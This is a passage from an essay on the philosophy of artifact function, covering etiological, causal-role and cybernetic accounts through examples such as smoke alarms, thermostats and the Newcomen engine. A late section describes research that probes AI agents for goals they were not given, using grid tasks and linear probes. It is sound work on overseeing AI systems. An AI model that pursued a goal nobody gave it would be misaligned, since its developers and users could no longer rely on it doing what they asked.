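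Eaton's historical evidence is better. Thomas Edison saw his phonograph of 1877 as a machine for dictation, for talking books for the blind, for teaching public speaking and for recording the last words of the dying. Music was almost an afterthought, and he was still resisting that use when he went into the phonograph business a decade later. But the public wanted music, and later makers kept or dropped each change to the machine according to how well it played music. Like Bell's telephone, this is evidence against the view that the inventor's intention fixes the function permanently, but not against Houkes and Vermaas's use plans.

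The table fork is harder for them because it is difficult to identify an inventor. According to Eaton, forks developed slowly from changes to other utensils, mainly the knife. The first had two widely spaced tines, for carving and serving. Forks with three and then four tines came later and were better at carrying food to the mouth. Once people could spear food with forks, knives no longer needed sharp points, and blunt table knives appeared. People also use forks to whisk eggs, crimp pie crusts and pull up weeds, but they don't keep making forks for those uses. Forks are for spearing food and carrying it to the mouth, and Eaton can say so without naming a designer.

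To show that this is more than a metaphor borrowed from biology, Eaton turns to living artifacts, organisms that people have bred for human ends. Breeders gave the basset hound long ears because the ears, along with the loose skin at its throat, trap and hold scent while the dog tracks small game. Americans stopped hunting with bassets long ago, but breeders still select for the ears, now because people find them cute, so the same ears have a different function. Eaton places breeding between natural selection, where nobody chooses anything, and toolmaking, where people choose among variants often produced on purpose. On this view the three differ only in degree, although Eaton grants that artifacts don't reproduce themselves, have no genes and don't form species.

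The comparison shows that selection can give a thing a function without a designer, though in these cases selection still depends on what people want. Breeders want long ears, buyers want an alarm that works, and Eaton measures an artifact's success by whether some members of a society value what it does. On the intentional theory, function depends on what somebody planned beforehand, whereas on Eaton's it depends on whether earlier specimens satisfied people well enough to be worth copying.

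### The first unit of a new device

Vermaas and Houkes raised the main objection to the copying condition in 2003. The first smoke alarm was not a copy of earlier smoke alarms, so under this condition it had no function, even though its inventor built it solely to warn people of smoke. If it had stayed silent in a room full of smoke, anyone would have said that it had failed.

Preston accepts the first half of this. In her view a novel prototype has no proper function, but it can have a system function (her term for a function in the causal-role sense) for as long as it actually contributes something to a larger system. This puts it in much the same position as the beer in the saucer. Copies of the prototype acquire a proper function once people reproduce it for what it does.

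Suppose an inventor builds the first photoelectric alarm and tests it with a smouldering rag. The horn sounds, so the alarm has a system function. A few days later a solder joint cracks and the alarm stops working. It has lost its system function because it no longer has the capacity to respond to smoke, and it never had a proper function because it has no history of copying. On Preston's account, the device as a whole is now not supposed to do anything, so the inventor looking for the fault is not looking for a malfunction of the alarm.

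Preston could reply that the inventor needs no standards for judging the alarm on Friday beyond what it did on Monday and what she wants it to do. The alarm does fail by both standards, but so does any broken alarm bought in a shop. If these standards are enough to make sense of malfunction in the inventor's case, it is hard to see why anybody needs proper functions to make sense of it in other cases.

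A better reply is that the lamp, sensor, horn and solder were all ordinary goods with long histories of their own. A cracked joint is a bad joint by the standards of soldering, so it counts as a malfunction under the etiological theory, though only of a component. This reply doesn't help if every part works but the inventor has put the sensor at an angle where scattered light never reaches it. The alarm is then useless even though nothing with a history has failed.

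Preston wants her theory to allow for phantom functions, like that of the nazar, which has never warded off an evil eye. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* raises the objection that her criterion for them is inconsistent with her account of how copies of new prototypes get their functions. If the second smoke alarm is for detecting smoke because the first one detected it, the second nazar can't have acquired its function in the same way, because the first one didn't ward off anything. If people's belief in the nazar is enough to give the copy its function, then belief has replaced the successful performance that her account of copies relies on.

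Eaton responds differently, by doubting that any invention is wholly new. Some twenty years before Edison, Scott de Martinville had built a device that recorded sound but couldn't play it back, and a few months before Edison's patent Charles Cros had a machine that did both. The history is good, but it doesn't answer Vermaas and Houkes. Their question still applies to the first machine that could play a recording, since its predecessors couldn't do this and so had no such function to pass on.

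Millikan's second condition is more promising. It lets a thing get a function from whatever produced it. If a mechanism has the proper function of doing F, and normally does F by producing something like A, then A has a "derived" proper function of doing F. For example, a chameleon's skin mechanisms have the function of hiding it. When it sits on a shade of green that no chameleon has met before, they produce a pattern that no chameleon has worn before, and that pattern still has the function of hiding the animal. An artifact's producing mechanism is the inventor's intention. Intentions have a history too, and on Millikan's account their proper function is to bring about what is intended. So the first smoke alarm has the function of detecting smoke because the intention that produced it had the function of getting smoke detected.

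This gives the right answer for the inventor's alarm on Monday and on Friday, and for the badly angled sensor. But it relies on the designer's intention again, now explained by evolutionary history, so the problem of the empty plastic disc returns. Millikan says that a can opener designed on a totally new principle may be a can opener even if it doesn't work. By the same reasoning, a disc that somebody sincerely made to detect smoke seems to be a smoke detector. Houkes and Vermaas added a clause about justified belief to exclude such cases, but Millikan's rough definition has no equivalent.

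Capraru (2024), in *Teleological functional explanations*, objects that Millikan has described two things under one name. Someone could say, oddly but without contradiction, that the chameleon's mechanisms are for hiding it and that its present pattern has no function. If derived functions followed from the first condition, this would be a contradiction. Capraru proposes one formula for both. A thing has a function if the causal explanation of its origin puts it under a norm to have some effect and thereby to serve the ends of whatever produced it. For organs, the norm comes from what ancestral organs usually did, and for artifacts, from the maker's intention.

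The formula gives new devices their functions at once. It also lets an object have different functions for the people behind it, so a bridge's function may be trade for the authorities and winning votes for some politicians. But for artifacts the formula is very close to the simple intentional theory, and it lets in the plastic disc as well.

### How functions lapse

If a trait's function depends on its history, a theory of function must specify when past events stop being relevant. It will always be true that ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew, yet ostrich wings are no longer for flying. Capraru points out that etiological theorists have long accepted such cases without explaining how their theory allows them. Limiting the theory to recent history does not solve the problem, because what is recent for one species is ancient for another, and ancient events are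 still among the causes of a trait's presence.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths proposed that a trait loses a function once it has gone without usefully performing it for so long that, given the mutation rate and population size, a useless trait should have shrunk noticeably. Capraru replies that a useless trait can survive for other reasons, for example because its gene is close to a useful one. He also asks why the mutation rate should affect whether a wing is still for flying.

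His own answer distinguishes causing from explaining. Archduke Franz Karl's marriage to Princess Sophie led to the birth of Franz Joseph, who helped to start the First World War, but nobody explains the war by citing the marriage. Likewise, a trait keeps a function only as long as past performances still help to explain why today's specimens exist. To determine what is normal for a present-day wing, one gives more weight to what its forerunners did the closer they are to it in the causal chain. For the ostrich, flight is so far back in that chain that it gets almost no weight.

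Capraru argues this for biological traits and holds that artifacts get their functions from intentions, but the idea also fits well with a theory based on copying. Eaton's example of the cigarette-lighter socket in cars is a good test. Carmakers first fitted the socket for lighters, but today drivers mostly plug other devices into it, and the lighter is typically an optional extra. Past lighters are part of every socket's causal history, but they explain very little about why a manufacturer puts a socket in this year's model. The socket has therefore largely lost one function and gained another without any change to the metal.

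However, what explains a thing depends on what one wants to know. The socket is in the car because people use it to charge phones, but it has its peculiar shape because it was designed for cigarette lighters. Capraru grants that explanatory relevance varies with the project, and relies on the weighting to determine what is normal now. He does not say how steeply the weights should fall, so his account gives no date on which a function ends. For artifacts that seems right, or at least harmless, since there was probably no particular year in which the socket stopped being for lighters.

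### A role in a larger system

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function by its role in explaining how a system does something complicated, without reference to history. An assembly line can make a finished product because each station can do a simpler task and the stations work in a certain order. A worker on the line can do many things, such as whistle, but his function is the task one has to mention to explain how the line makes the product.

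The definition needs five terms. Let s be the system and ψ (psi) something that s can do. Let x be a part of s and φ (phi) something that x can do. Let A be an analytical account, which is an explanation of how s can ψ that breaks this capacity down into simpler ones and describes how they fit together. Relative to A, the function of x in s is to φ if and only if:

- x can φ in s; and
- A adequately and appropriately explains how s can ψ, in part by citing x's capacity to φ.

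In the example of a photoelectric smoke alarm, x is the light sensor, s is the alarm, ψ is sounding a horn when smoke gets in, and φ is passing a current when light falls on the sensor. The account A is the usual explanation of the design, in which smoke scatters the lamp's light onto the sensor and the sensor's current switches on the horn when it exceeds a threshold. The parts can detect smoke only together. The sensor's function in the alarm is to pass a current when light falls on it, because it can do so and A relies on that capacity to explain how the alarm works. The sensor also has weight and gets slightly warm, but these aren't functions because they play no part in A.

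Preston's slug trap fits the same pattern. Here s is a saucer of beer sunk into a flower bed, ψ is getting rid of slugs, x is the beer, and φ is luring slugs in and drowning them. On this account, the smell attracts the slugs, they crawl in, and they don't get out, so luring and drowning slugs is the beer's function in the trap. The beer had this function the first time anyone tried it, even though nobody had ever brewed beer for that purpose.

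The example shows why Preston wants both theories. On the etiological theory alone, the beer in the flower bed is only for drinking, which leaves out its role in catching slugs. Cummins's theory alone covers that role but gives drinking no special status, since beer plays one role in a pub and another in a garden. With both theories, Preston can say that flat beer is bad beer, even if it catches slugs perfectly well. If a brewery began to produce a cheap beer for gardeners because it caught slugs, catching slugs would become a proper function of that beer.

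### Too many functions and no malfunction

Critics object that Cummins's causal-role theory assigns functions too freely. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, observe that neurons transmit signals and produce heat, and that the theory counts both as functions. A smoke alarm likewise has the capacity to drain its battery, and every part that draws current contributes to that capacity.

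Cummins anticipated this objection, using the example of the circulatory system's noise, to which the heart contributes a throb. He replies that the value of an analysis depends on how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the system's, how different they are in kind, and how much organisation it takes to get from one to the other. The circulatory noise is only the sum of smaller noises, so there is little to analyse and little point in talking about functions. The same is true of the heat of neurons and the drain on the battery. Dong and Piccinini are therefore not quite fair when they say that the theory treats all causal roles equally, although Cummins admits that the distinction is one of degree.

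But Cummins's test measures how interesting an explanation is, and some unwanted capacities have interesting explanations. Steam from a shower can set off a photoelectric alarm, because water droplets scatter light much as smoke does. The explanation involves the same lamp, sensor, threshold and horn, in the same arrangement, as the explanation of how the alarm responds to smoke. If the analysis is good for smoke, it is equally good for steam, and by Cummins's criteria the sensor also has the function of helping to raise false alarms.

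Accidental effects raise a similar problem. Eaton borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a small nut works loose inside an engine and happens to land under a screw, where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. The nut belongs to the engine and helps it run, but nobody would say that the nut is for adjusting the valve.

Millikan suggests reconciling the two accounts by distinguishing functioning *as* something, which she thinks Cummins has explained, from having a purpose. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle without being for anything. Similarly, the nut functions as a valve adjuster, and the sensor functions as a cause of false alarms when there is steam, but neither claim is about what the thing is supposed to do. This is also the best way to read Preston's pluralism. It gives up the idea that causal roles alone determine what an artifact is for, and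 so answers the objection that they give artifacts too many functions.

Malfunction is a more serious problem, since the first clause of the definition requires that x can φ. A dead sensor can't pass a current, so it has no function in the alarm and there is nothing it is failing to do. Cummins concedes in a footnote that people do say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even when it can't. He attributes this to the intentions of designers and users, which he leaves out because the systems that interest him, such as brains and societies, mostly have no designer, or none that a scientist should appeal to. Boorse goes further and says that a broken artifact has no function until somebody repairs it. Eaton replies by asking what "repair" could then mean, if not restoring the artifact to a state in which it can do what it is for.

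Dong and Piccinini describe a newer reply from Brandon Conley (2023), who holds that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. The dead sensor counts as malfunctioning because it is one of a million with the same part number, and the others work. "Similar" is vague for organs, and Millikan would ask how similar a useless organ has to be to working ones, but manufacturers have largely settled the question for mass-produced parts.

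The reply does not work for a fault that affects every unit of a type, because the similar parts in similar systems then fail too. It also does not work for the inventor's badly angled sensor, because there are no similar alarms to compare hers with. Neither of Preston's two theories assigns a function to her alarm as a whole, which supports a warning by Houkes and Vermaas that straightforward combinations of theories of function tend to inherit the drawbacks of the theories they combine.

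### Components and whole artifacts

Engineers often talk as if an artifact's function followed from its physical and chemical structure, without mentioning plans, histories or goals. According to a 2006 analysis, the ICE theory, in which functions are relative to use plans, can make sense of this habit only for components. Engineers can ascribe a function to a component from the artifact's structure alone, but to ascribe one to the whole artifact, they also have to consider the goals for which people use it and the actions involved in using it.

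Cummins's definition helps to show why. For the sensor, the larger system is the alarm, which consists entirely of physical components. An engineer with the circuit diagram can trace how the sensor contributes without knowing who will buy the alarm or why. The alarm itself belongs to a household, whose stairs, closed doors and sleeping people don't appear in any circuit diagram.

Röhl and Jansen's heat exchanger, which heats in one system and cools in another, fits this account. A component's context is the machinery around it, so the structure of the surrounding plant may determine the exchanger's function even though the exchanger's own structure does not.

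Even so, an engineer cannot identify a component's function from structure alone. The engineer can use the same diagram to explain why the alarm sounds in smoke and why it sounds in steam. To say that the sensor is there to detect smoke, the engineer must already know that the alarm is meant to warn of smoke, which depends on what people want from it. The components' functions therefore depend on people's goals indirectly, through the function of the whole artifact. Engineers seldom need to mention this, because everyone involved knows what a smoke alarm is for.

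It is not always obvious where the whole artifact ends. If an electrician wires the alarm into a control panel that closes the fire doors in an office building, the alarm becomes a component, and anyone can tell from the wiring that it is there to send the panel a signal. Who needs to hear what, and where they should go, are then questions about the building's alarm system. If somebody takes out the horn and uses it as a doorbell, the horn changes from a component into a whole artifact. An engineer could work out its old function from a diagram, but to understand its new one, one has to know that visitors use it to announce themselves.

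## Purposes read off a machine's own behaviour

The theories discussed so far trace an artifact's function to people, who plan it, copy it or want something from the system it belongs to. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that a machine such as a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in its own right, and that an observer can recognise this from its behaviour. Someone who watched the torpedo turn each time a ship turned could work out what it was heading for without knowing who built it or why.

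Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

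### Which machines have purposes of their own

Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside what an object is made of and how its parts fit together, and consider only how its output relates to its input. They call any change of an object with respect to its surroundings behaviour, and then classify it:

- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and otherwise passive. A bird soaring on the wind is passive in this sense.
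- Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for that.
- Teleological behaviour is predictive if it allows for where the goal is going to be. An amoeba merely follows a source, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be.

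Most machines have no purpose of their own under this scheme. Designers make a roulette wheel to behave at random. They make a clock for a purpose, but its movement doesn't lead to any final condition. People can aim a gun at something, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun itself works, whereas it is part of how the torpedo works.

Like the clock, the smoke alarm doesn't seem to behave purposefully. It powers its horn from its own battery, but the noise doesn't affect the smoke, and the alarm receives no signal about whether anybody woke up. An artifact can therefore have an obvious function without behaving purposefully, so this theory doesn't explain what artifacts in general are for.

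Under the classification, all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal, yet a machine that someone has set to hit a light counts as purposeful even if it is insensitive to light. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that in the simpler kind of purposeful behaviour a signal only starts the action, while in teleological behaviour signals keep steering it. This fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not the machine, because only the person who aimed it saw the light. The machine's purpose then looks like that person's. A machine whose behaviour is teleological is a better candidate for having a purpose of its own.

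### Error and correction

Feedback is a loop in which a device changes its surroundings and those changes in turn affect the device. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, explains it with a toilet tank. The float falls with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. The feedback is negative because the device counteracts any departure from the set level.

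A thermostat does the same with temperature. Suppose one controls a unit that can heat or cool a room, with the set point at 20°C. The error is the set point minus the actual temperature, so in a room at 17°C it is 3 degrees. If the unit changes the temperature by half the error every ten minutes, and no heat leaks through the walls, the room goes from 17°C to 18.5°C, then to 19.25°C, then to about 19.6°C. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops to 16°C, the error becomes 4 degrees and the next correction is 2 degrees, without the thermostat needing any information about the window.

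More generally, if each correction is *k* times the error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. With *k* at 0.5, the error halves every time. With *k* at 2.5, the unit overcorrects so much that the room at 17°C jumps to 24.5°C, then falls to 13.25°C, and the swings keep growing. In this simple model the error dies away only if *k* is between 0 and 2. If an installer crosses the wires so that *k* is negative, the feedback becomes positive. With *k* at −0.5, for example, the unit cools a cold room from 17°C to 15.5°C and then to 13.25°C.

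Rosenblueth and colleagues compared overcorrection in machines with a symptom of damage to the brain's cerebellum. A patient lifting a glass of water swings it more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and spills the water. They suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls this kind of feedback. The comparison was important to them because it showed that one analysis could cover both machines and bodies. The analysis also needs no future cause, since the correction responds to a present error.

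### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions included far too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a perfectly static object would exhibit "behaviour" if things around it moved. He also noticed that the three never defined "correlation", and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation.

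Nahas reports two of his counterexamples: a roulette wheel to which somebody adds a weight, and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. Both reach a definite final condition, and the clock's coincides with the New Year, so both should count as purposeful. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

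Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. They accepted the consequence about the roulette wheel that he found absurd. According to Nahas, they revised the classification so that passive behaviour could also be purposeful, with the weighted wheel and the compass needle as examples. They also insisted that one must recognise a purpose from the act, not by speculating about the nature of whatever performs it.

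Their best example is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. It makes hardly any difference to the man, because either way he should expect the car to turn when he does. But the driver may want to inherit his money, in which case she would brake if she learned that he had changed his will. The mechanical car has no such further purpose unless somebody gave it one. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar distinction between carrying out a purpose and merely serving one, and Nahas argues that the cybernetic account cannot capture it.

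Another difficulty is that the goal may not exist. Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher who wrote about purposive behaviour a generation earlier, gave the example of hunting for a pin where there is none. A torpedo can likewise search an empty sea. Its behaviour then has nothing to be correlated with, and it receives no signal from a goal. The natural solution is to ask what the torpedo would steer towards if something were there, so an observer has to know more than what actually happened.

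### The marble and the faulty thermostat

Asking what would have happened also deals with the broken clock. Nothing in the clock linked the position of its hands to the arrival of the New Year. If it had been running an hour slow, it would presumably have stopped with its hands in the same position but an hour after the New Year, or at midnight with its hands in a different position.

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel proposed two tests for goal-directedness, which Okasha (2022) describes in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. A goal-directed system has plasticity, meaning it can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes. It also has persistence, meaning internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. A thermostat passes both tests because it can bring a room to the set temperature from either 17°C or 23°C and keep it there when someone opens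 a window.

A marble in a bowl comes close to passing these tests too. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, and it rolls back if somebody flicks it. The original classification allowed one to exclude the marble because its behaviour is passive, but this was no longer possible once the weighted roulette wheel was included. Nagel added a requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude things that simply follow from a physical law. Okasha calls it somewhat obscure. Roughly, whatever does the correcting must be able to vary independently of what it corrects. If somebody cuts the wire between the thermostat's sensor and the heater, the room will get colder while the heater does nothing. The force on the marble can't vary independently of the marble's position in this way, because that position and the shape of the bowl determine the force.

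This is a reasonable way to separate the two, but it requires knowing how the parts are connected, or interfering with them, and not just watching the marble roll and the room warm up. The 1943 method left internal structure out. Okasha makes a related criticism of Nagel. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an internal program makes a process goal-directed, and Nagel rejected this on the ground that people can't observe the program. People may well judge by watching, but that doesn't show that behaviour makes a process goal-directed.

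Feedback also doesn't determine what a thermostat is for. Suppose its sensor reads three degrees high. With the dial at 20°C, the room settles at 17°C and returns to that temperature whenever something warms or cools it. An observer who couldn't see the dial would conclude that the thermostat was working perfectly with a target of 17°C, although the householder had set it to 20°C and it was faulty. If a fuse then blows, the room drifts to the outdoor temperature and the behaviour no longer indicates any goal, though the thermostat is still supposed to keep the room warm.

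Behaviour alone therefore can't account for malfunction here, but goals may still give a reason to exclude unwanted capacities, which Cummins's causal-role theory had trouble excluding. Tugby, in *Teleology*, defends the view that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system, as a thermostat's bimetallic strip does by gauging the temperature. But if the goal is read off behaviour, a sensor that reads high still contributes to the goal of keeping the room at 17°C, so this view gives no reason to call it faulty.

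An artifact's goal and its function often coincide, but it is better to treat them as distinct. Okasha observes that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gives the example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. This behaviour keeps the light around them roughly constant, which one can check with lamps, but Wright thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. A torpedo that steers towards engine noise could show the same gap. If it follows a noisy decoy, it reaches the goal that its behaviour reveals but doesn't do what the navy bought it for, which is to sink the ship.

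Perry suspected that genuine purpose requires learning. An animal that learns by trial and error keeps trying until something works, so its own efforts show what counts as success. This would at least give behaviour an internal standard of failure. An ordinary thermostat has no such standard, since it makes the same kind of correction however often it leaves the family cold.

### Two design stances

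If a device's behaviour doesn't determine what it is for, an observer has to assume something more to find an answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described such assumptions as "stances" that people take to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, they apply the laws of nature to its physical state. From the design stance, they assume that its parts have functions and will perform them, as when they predict what a radio will do from the function of each component. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to reach its goals.

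Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, found Dennett's design stance ambiguous. Dennett argues that designers' intentions are irrelevant, since people can use an old iron as a doorstop or a mainframe computer as a boat anchor. Yet he also predicts a chess computer's moves from knowledge of how it was designed, and describes reverse engineering as reconstructing the engineers' reasons. Vermaas and colleagues propose keeping both versions of the stance. In the teleological design stance, the person making the prediction assigns the purpose and functions. In the intentional designer stance, that person assumes that a designer assigned them and infers them from the designer's likely goals and beliefs.

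An engineer who describes how an artifact functions may or may not be referring to an intended effect. A door buzzer's function is to make a sound or, more broadly, to let a visitor tell the people inside that someone is at the door. Both descriptions refer to an effect that designers and users want. But an engineer investigating a gas tank explosion may report that an electrical switch functioned as a detonator, without suggesting that anybody designed it to be one.

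Vermaas and colleagues rely on a review by Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen for psychology and archaeology. Psychologists have tested how people classify objects that were made for one job and used for another, or that are poorly suited to the job they were made for. They agree that people give some weight to the designer's intention, but disagree about how much. In archaeology, the review discusses Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper. The vessels might be batteries, judging by what they could do. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, and that the makers added the metals because they believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror.

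The psychological findings show how people think about artifacts, which is relevant to what the concept of function means but doesn't prove that people are right. The vessels are more informative, because the two stances lead to different conclusions about the same objects. Whichever hypothesis is correct, the vessels show that a good physical fit is weak evidence of what something was for.

The teleological design stance also gives less support to the idea of purposes in machines than it may seem to. Vermaas and colleagues adopt Searle's view that people assign functions relative to their own purposes or values. The investigator calls the switch a detonator because he is explaining an explosion. This account replaces the designer with the observer, so the purpose still comes from a person. Someone who only wants to know how warm the room will be can predict this very well by treating the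 faulty thermostat as a device for holding 17°C, but to explain why the dial reads 20, they have to refer to the people who made it.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician who worked on management, summed up the behavioural view in the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. People usually apply the maxim to organisations, often to reject official accounts of their purpose.

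This is good advice as a warning against trusting stated aims. Suppose a landlord says that the smoke alarms in his building are there to protect the tenants. Every year the inspectors count the alarms and leave satisfied, while the tenants complain that the batteries are dead and the landlord does nothing. It is reasonable to conclude that he installed the alarms to pass inspections. His conduct is better evidence of his aims than his statement, because he knew about the batteries and could easily have replaced them. If he hadn't known, the dead batteries would show carelessness at most.

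As a definition, the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does makes failure impossible. A system fails when what it does falls short of its purpose, which can't happen if the two are the same. An alarm with a dead sensor would have the purpose of staying silent, so it would be fulfilling its purpose. Every side effect would also be a purpose.

The blogger Scott Alexander renewed the dispute in 2025 with his essay *Come On, Obviously the Purpose of a System Is Not What It Does*. One of his counterexamples is a cancer hospital that cures about two-thirds of its patients, although its doctors are trying to cure as many as they can. This refutes the definition but not the warning. The hospital's conduct, examined closely, is good evidence for its stated aim, since the doctors adopt better treatments when they can get them and don't stop work once they have cured two-thirds of their patients.

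A defender of the maxim could therefore restrict it to the results that a system restores when something disturbs them. This again ties purpose to feedback, and it gives sensible answers about the hospital and the landlord, who would presumably hurry to replace an alarm that an inspector found missing. It also allows for temporary failures. But it doesn't help with a fault present from the start, such as a sensor that has always read three degrees high.

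### Looking for goals in AI agents

Researchers have a practical reason to infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour, because the system may not pursue a goal that a developer writes into its instructions. *Introducing Project Telos*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, describes an attempt to detect and measure goals by combining behavioural tests with examination of a model's internal workings.

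Arghal and colleagues start from the idea that one may attribute a goal to an agent if the goal helps to explain what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning, an established technique, is similarly used to find the reward function (a numerical score) that the observed behaviour would maximise. But many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and the technique assumes that the agent acts optimally. Arghal and colleagues instead propose a goal, a broader notion than a reward function, and test how closely the agent's actions fit it, allowing for mistakes.

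In the first experiments, a language model is told to reach a certain square on a two-dimensional grid and chooses its moves. The baseline test compares its choices with the best possible ones. The researchers then rotate, reflect or transpose the grid, which doesn't change the difficulty of the task. If the agent keeps heading for where the goal used to be, it was probably not pursuing the intended goal. In harder tests, the researchers add walls, shift the goal or move the agent to another square halfway through. They also add complications such as a key that the agent must fetch first or a limit on steps. In effect, these experiments test for Nagel's plasticity and persistence.

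The researchers examine the network's internal workings with linear probes, simple statistical models trained to estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the goal, from the network's internal activity. If they move the goal square and the probe's estimate changes to match, they have some evidence that the network tracks the goal.

The results in this first report are preliminary and concern behaviour in an easy setting. The researchers showed the model the whole grid and asked for its move from each square separately, with no record of earlier moves. On one grid the model found an optimal path. On another, its moves from two neighbouring squares pointed at each other, so an agent following them would go back and forth forever. Elsewhere its move led into a wall. Arghal and colleagues saw such errors on many grids. They ask whether a preference for certain directions could explain the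 errors, and how close to optimal an agent must be before its behaviour counts as goal-directed.

Going back and forth is an error only because the instruction named a different square. Someone who didn't know the instruction and applied Beer's maxim as a definition would have to say that the agent's purpose was to go back and forth. The probes could help distinguish incompetence from a different goal. If an agent kept missing the goal square but accurately encoded its distance from some other square, it might be pursuing that one instead. But a model may encode a distance without using it to choose a move. Testing this would require changing the encoded distance and seeing whether the moves changed too.

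Opening up the faulty thermostat would help in a similar way. An electrician would find a circuit that compares the sensor's reading with 20, and so could tell that the device was missing a target of 20 rather than hitting a target of 17. But if the factory had fitted the wrong circuit, one that compares an accurate reading with 17 while the dial is set to 20, the electrician would find a device that regulates exactly to its internal setting. The electrician could call it faulty only because of the dial setting and what the buyer expected. Similarly, a probe might one day reveal that an AI agent is pursuing a goal nobody gave it, but we would need the developer's or user's instructions to tell that the goal was wrong.

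## Whether purposes explain anything about technology

People explain artifacts by their purposes all the time. If a child asks why there is a plastic disc on the ceiling, "so that we wake up if there's a fire" is a better answer than an account of how smoke scatters light inside it. Other cases suggest that purposes help people judge technology but don't help explain it. An electrician who opens a faulty thermostat can trace everything the heater does to a current or a switch, and needs to know what the buyer wanted only to call the result wrong. The usual objection to teleological explanations, which explain things by their purposes, is that they explain something by an event that comes after it.

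### Causes that come too late

Suppose a smoke alarm sounds at 3:00 and the family wakes at 3:01. If the waking explains the sounding, then a later event seems to have caused an earlier one. The problem is worse if everybody sleeps through the noise, because then the event that is supposed to explain the sounding never happened.

The standard answer for artifacts is that the cause is somebody's earlier idea of the result. A designer wanted a fire alarm to wake sleeping families, believed that a loud horn would do so, and put one in. Her idea came before the alarm, and she would have had it even if no family had ever woken. "The alarm has a horn so that people will wake" is therefore short for an ordinary causal explanation that includes what the designer wanted and believed.

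This deals with the problem about time, but an idea of a result is not quite enough. The designer foresaw just as early that the horn would drain the battery and frighten the dog, but she fitted the horn because of the one result she wanted. The explanation therefore still involves a purpose, although it is now hers and not the alarm's. Her idea also doesn't explain how the alarm works, or whether it does, since somebody with the same idea could have made an empty disc. And if Eaton is right about the table fork, some artifacts got their shape through many small changes, without anyone having the finished design in mind.

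*Intentional Actions and Final Causes* argues that an intentional action is a process that happens for the sake of an end, and that people must already be able to act for ends before they can picture their actions and consciously begin them. If so, the standard answer moves the purpose from the alarm to the designer but doesn't reduce it to anything else. The argument concerns human action, so it gives no reason to think that alarms have ends of their own.

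### Kroes and the steam engine

Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, examined explanations in which an object's structure explains its function, which he calls technological explanations. They run in the opposite direction from saying that the body has a heart in order to pump blood, where the function explains the structure. He thinks every adequate design contains a technological explanation, at least implicitly. A designer starts with a requirement, such as tightening screws, and has to show that the proposed object will meet it because of how it is built.

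His example is the Newcomen engine, which drained mines from about 1712. It works like this:

1. A fire turns water in a boiler into steam, which takes up far more space than the water did.
2. Someone opens the steam valve. Steam enters the cylinder, and its pressure, together with the weight of the water in the pump pipes, raises the piston.
3. Someone closes the valve and injects cold water. The steam condenses and leaves a partial vacuum.
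4. The atmosphere pushes the piston down with a force of about one kilogram on each square centimetre. On a piston half a metre across, a perfect vacuum would give a force of nearly two tonnes.
5. The piston pulls down one end of a great beam, and the other end lifts the pump rods. The steam valve then opens again.

Some physical phenomena, a description of the engine's design, and a series of actions are together meant to explain why the engine's function is to drive pumps. At first sight, this looks like a straightforward deduction.

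Kroes considers two objections to that. One is that words such as "piston" and "valve" already describe parts by what they are for, so a description of structure that uses them also describes function. He thinks this is only an inconvenience, since an engineer could replace each word with a description of the part's shape and material, though the explanation would be much longer.

The other objection succeeds, because the description implies that the pump rods go up and down but not that moving them is the engine's function. Similarly, the moon's motion explains the tides, but making tides is not the moon's function. If a mill owner connected the beam to a flywheel that drives spinning machines, the engine would have a different function, although the boiler, steam and piston would behave as before. The function therefore doesn't follow from the description, since the same premises would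 then prove two different functions.

Kroes counts the beam, but not the pump rods, as part of the engine. Extending the description to the whole installation, pumps included, would still not settle the function, because it would no more identify the drained water as the purpose than a physical description of a smoke alarm identifies the noise as its purpose.

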